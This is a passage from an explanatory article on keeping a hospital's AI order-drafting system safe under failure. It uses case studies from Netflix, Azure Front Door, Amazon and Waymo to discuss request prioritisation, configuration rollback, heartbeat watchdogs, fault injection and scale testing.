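| Order drafting | CRITICAL | 10 | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| Guideline lookups | SHEDDABLE_PLUS | 20 | 60 | 10 | 6 or 7 |
| Analytics | SHEDDABLE | 6 | 60 | 3 | 0 |

Dose checks rank above drafting because physicians can write an order themselves, whereas an unchecked draft is dangerous. A draft becomes an approved order only if it and both of its checks get through. With a 50% chance at each step, an average of one draft in eight is approved without priorities, whereas all ten drafts get through with them.

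If a server then failed and cut capacity to 50 units, the dose checks would still get their 20 and drafting would get the other 30, enough for five drafts. Physicians would have to look up guidelines elsewhere.

Refusing requests also takes some work. If each refusal uses a tenth of a unit, the roughly 19 refusals in the first minute use about two units. Google warns that refusing a very simple request can take almost as much work as serving it, so it also has clients hold back requests once a server has refused many of theirs.

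A guideline lookup that forms part of a draft should have the same priority as the draft, or the system will refuse the lookup and stall the draft. A dose check on a draft needs a higher priority than the draft, but it inherits the draft's priority. Netflix lets services lower a request's priority but never raise it, so a hospital with the same rule would have to give drafts top priority too for their dose checks to have it.

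Running the dose check on its own small server avoids this difficulty. Netflix prefers shared servers because urgent requests can then take capacity from less urgent ones, but the dose check needs only 20 units even at the peak. Reserving them ties up little capacity, and the check then doesn't depend on every other program labelling its requests correctly.

### When the last known good version is bad

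After a faulty change, the quickest repair is often to restore the last known good configuration. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how this failed in Microsoft's Front Door service, which directs web traffic for hundreds of thousands of customers.

On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration passed every health check because it didn't cause a crash until later, during a clean-up of old data. By then, the system had sent the configuration worldwide and saved it as the last known good version. The crash also took down the programs serving traffic, and reloading every customer's settings took about 4.5 hours.

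Microsoft now completes all processing of a new configuration before a health check can pass. A separate process called the Food Taster, which serves no customers, loads each new configuration first, so a bad one can crash only that process. The programs that serve traffic also keep running on their old configuration if the process that manages them crashes.

With the extra stages, customers' own changes took about 45 minutes instead of 5–10. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the delay had fallen to about 20 minutes by March.

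The hospital could load a new dose table into a spare copy of the check and test it with a few hundred orders already known to be safe or unsafe. It should also keep several dated versions and call a table "good" only after a day or more of normal use. Going back to an older table can restore an unsafe limit that the update corrected, so staff should keep urgent corrections in a separate list that isn't erased when they switch back.

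### Watchdogs and false stops

A watchdog is a timer that stops an action unless another component keeps resetting it, as with the expiring permission for the emergency stop. For the dose limit, a small program could send order entry a heartbeat signal every ten seconds. If the heartbeats stop, order entry no longer accepts the assistant's drafts. The program should send each heartbeat only after the dose check has blocked a test order. Otherwise, the heartbeats would continue even if the check were approving everything.

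The hospital has to decide how many missing heartbeats justify a stop. In the table, each heartbeat is assumed to have a 1% chance of arriving late on a normal day and a 20% chance under heavy load, independently of the others.

| Missing heartbeats before a stop | Approximate delay | False stops, normal day | False stops, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 86 a day | 1,382 a day |
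| 3 | 30 seconds | One every four months | 55 a day |
| 6 | 60 seconds | Practically none | One every two days |

Waiting for six heartbeats is worth the longer delay because it still lets through only one or two drafts after a real failure. But heartbeats are often late together under heavy load, so the actual number of false stops would probably be higher.

Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, measured false alarms among machines that check on one another. When they overloaded 4 machines out of 100, healthy machines reported other healthy machines as failed hundreds of times. In their remedy, a machine that misses several expected replies waits longer before reporting another as failed, because it may be slow itself.

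In further tests with 128 copies of the program, false alarms fell from 339,002 to 5,193. The median time to detect a real failure stayed at about 12.4 seconds, though the slowest 0.1% of detections took at least 21.2 seconds, up from 19.4. Dadgar and colleagues tested their own company's software, but they ran a controlled experiment and published the counts, which is more evidence than most of the other protections have.

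A safety watchdog still needs a fixed deadline. If messages from every component stop reaching order entry, the network is probably at fault, but drafts should stop anyway because no one can tell whether the dose check is working.

The rule should be different for a watchdog that removes servers. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains that watchdogs can crash servers that are only short of processor time, which leaves even fewer to handle the load. In Amazon's October outage, health checks failed on healthy machines because new servers had not yet received their network settings, and the system took working machines out of service. AWS is now limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove this way.

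Stopping is acceptable for the hospital assistant, but a stopped car can block a road. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

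Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block emergency services in an earthquake or fire. Waymo is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross intersections more decisively. A confirmation step that works for one uncertain car also needs enough capacity to handle requests from the whole fleet at once.

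### Tests that reveal hidden dependencies

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see what else stops working. Netflix uses it to check whether it has ranked requests correctly by importance. Engineers make a supposedly unimportant request fail and confirm that viewers can still play their programmes. They also make important requests fail, expecting this to affect playback, and the system then repeats each request normally so that the viewer doesn't lose the programme. Engineers found that some supposedly unimportant requests were critical, while some important ones had adequate fallbacks.

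The hospital could switch off one component at a time, first with invented patients and then during a quiet hour with staff standing by.

| Switched off | What should happen | Problem the test might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Running servers continue, and a restarted one loads its saved settings | The restarted server asks the control plane for the dose table |
| Guideline retrieval | The assistant drafts without guidelines | Each draft waits for the search to time out |
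| Audit log store | The assistant's orders wait, while physicians' own orders go through | Every order in the hospital waits |
| Dose-limit check | The assistant's drafts stop within a minute | Warnings on physicians' own orders disappear too |

These tests should cover services that return wrong answers as well as services that don't respond. Amazon had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-data service if that service failed. In October 2025, the service returned invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate users for nearly three hours.

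A recovery drill tests whether staff and software can restore the service. Microsoft has run such drills on Front Door since late 2025. In January 2026, engineers injected a faulty configuration, the Food Taster crashed as intended, and the update stopped within about five seconds without affecting customers. In February, they simulated the loss of all of Front Door, and critical Azure services switched to their backups without affecting traffic. Microsoft reported these results itself, and the drills covered only failures its engineers had thought of. The hospital's drills should also include break-glass access.

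Load tests must include logging and filters. Suppose the model can answer 100 requests a second, the filter can screen 80, and the log store accepts 600 entries a second. If each request produces ten entries, the deployment can screen and fully log only 60 requests a second, but testing the model alone gives a limit of 100. If the filter fails open, a test that counts only successful responses won't reveal the filter's limit, because unfiltered answers still arrive on time. Testers should therefore also count filtered answers and stored log entries.

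Netflix runs load tests on its live systems. In one successful test, engineers raised the load on a group of servers to four times its normal level. The servers refused some requests until three more joined, and after about three minutes they were serving every request. Netflix tests one group at a time in each region, prefers to test when the responsible engineers are at work, and stops all tests if it detects any effect on customers. A hospital should be more cautious, since a failed dose check can harm a patient.

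### Why small test environments miss failures

Some kinds of work grow faster than the system, as the load from OpenAI's telemetry service did in December 2024. But testers can miss a problem even when the work grows in proportion to the system. Front Door's recovery time increased with its total number of customers. At that rate, a test environment with 1% of those customers would have recovered in under three minutes instead of 4.5 hours, and no one would have noticed a problem.

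Timeouts can turn a gradual slowdown into a complete failure. Suppose a manager can renew 100 leases a second and each attempt expires after five minutes, so it can process 30,000 leases in that time. A test with 3,000 machines finishes in 30 seconds, and one with 30,000 only just succeeds. With 60,000, half the attempts expire before the manager reaches them. They then rejoin the queue, so the overload can sustain itself. Amazon hasn't published the real figures for its October outage, but the mechanism was the same. It had tested EC2 at scale and is now adding tests of lease recovery.

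Rare coincidences also seldom occur in small test environments. If two programs collide on average once in every 10 million updates, a test system that makes 10,000 updates a day will have a collision about once in nearly three years, while a live system that makes 100 million updates a day will have about ten a day.

Testing at several sizes helps engineers predict whether recovery will outlast a timeout as the system grows. If recovery takes one minute with 100 machines, two with 200 and four with 400, engineers can estimate the time for 10,000 and compare it with every timeout in the system. They can also shorten the timeouts in a small test to see what happens when work can't finish in time. Rare collisions between programs are harder to find this way, so engineers may have to delay one program deliberately while another runs.
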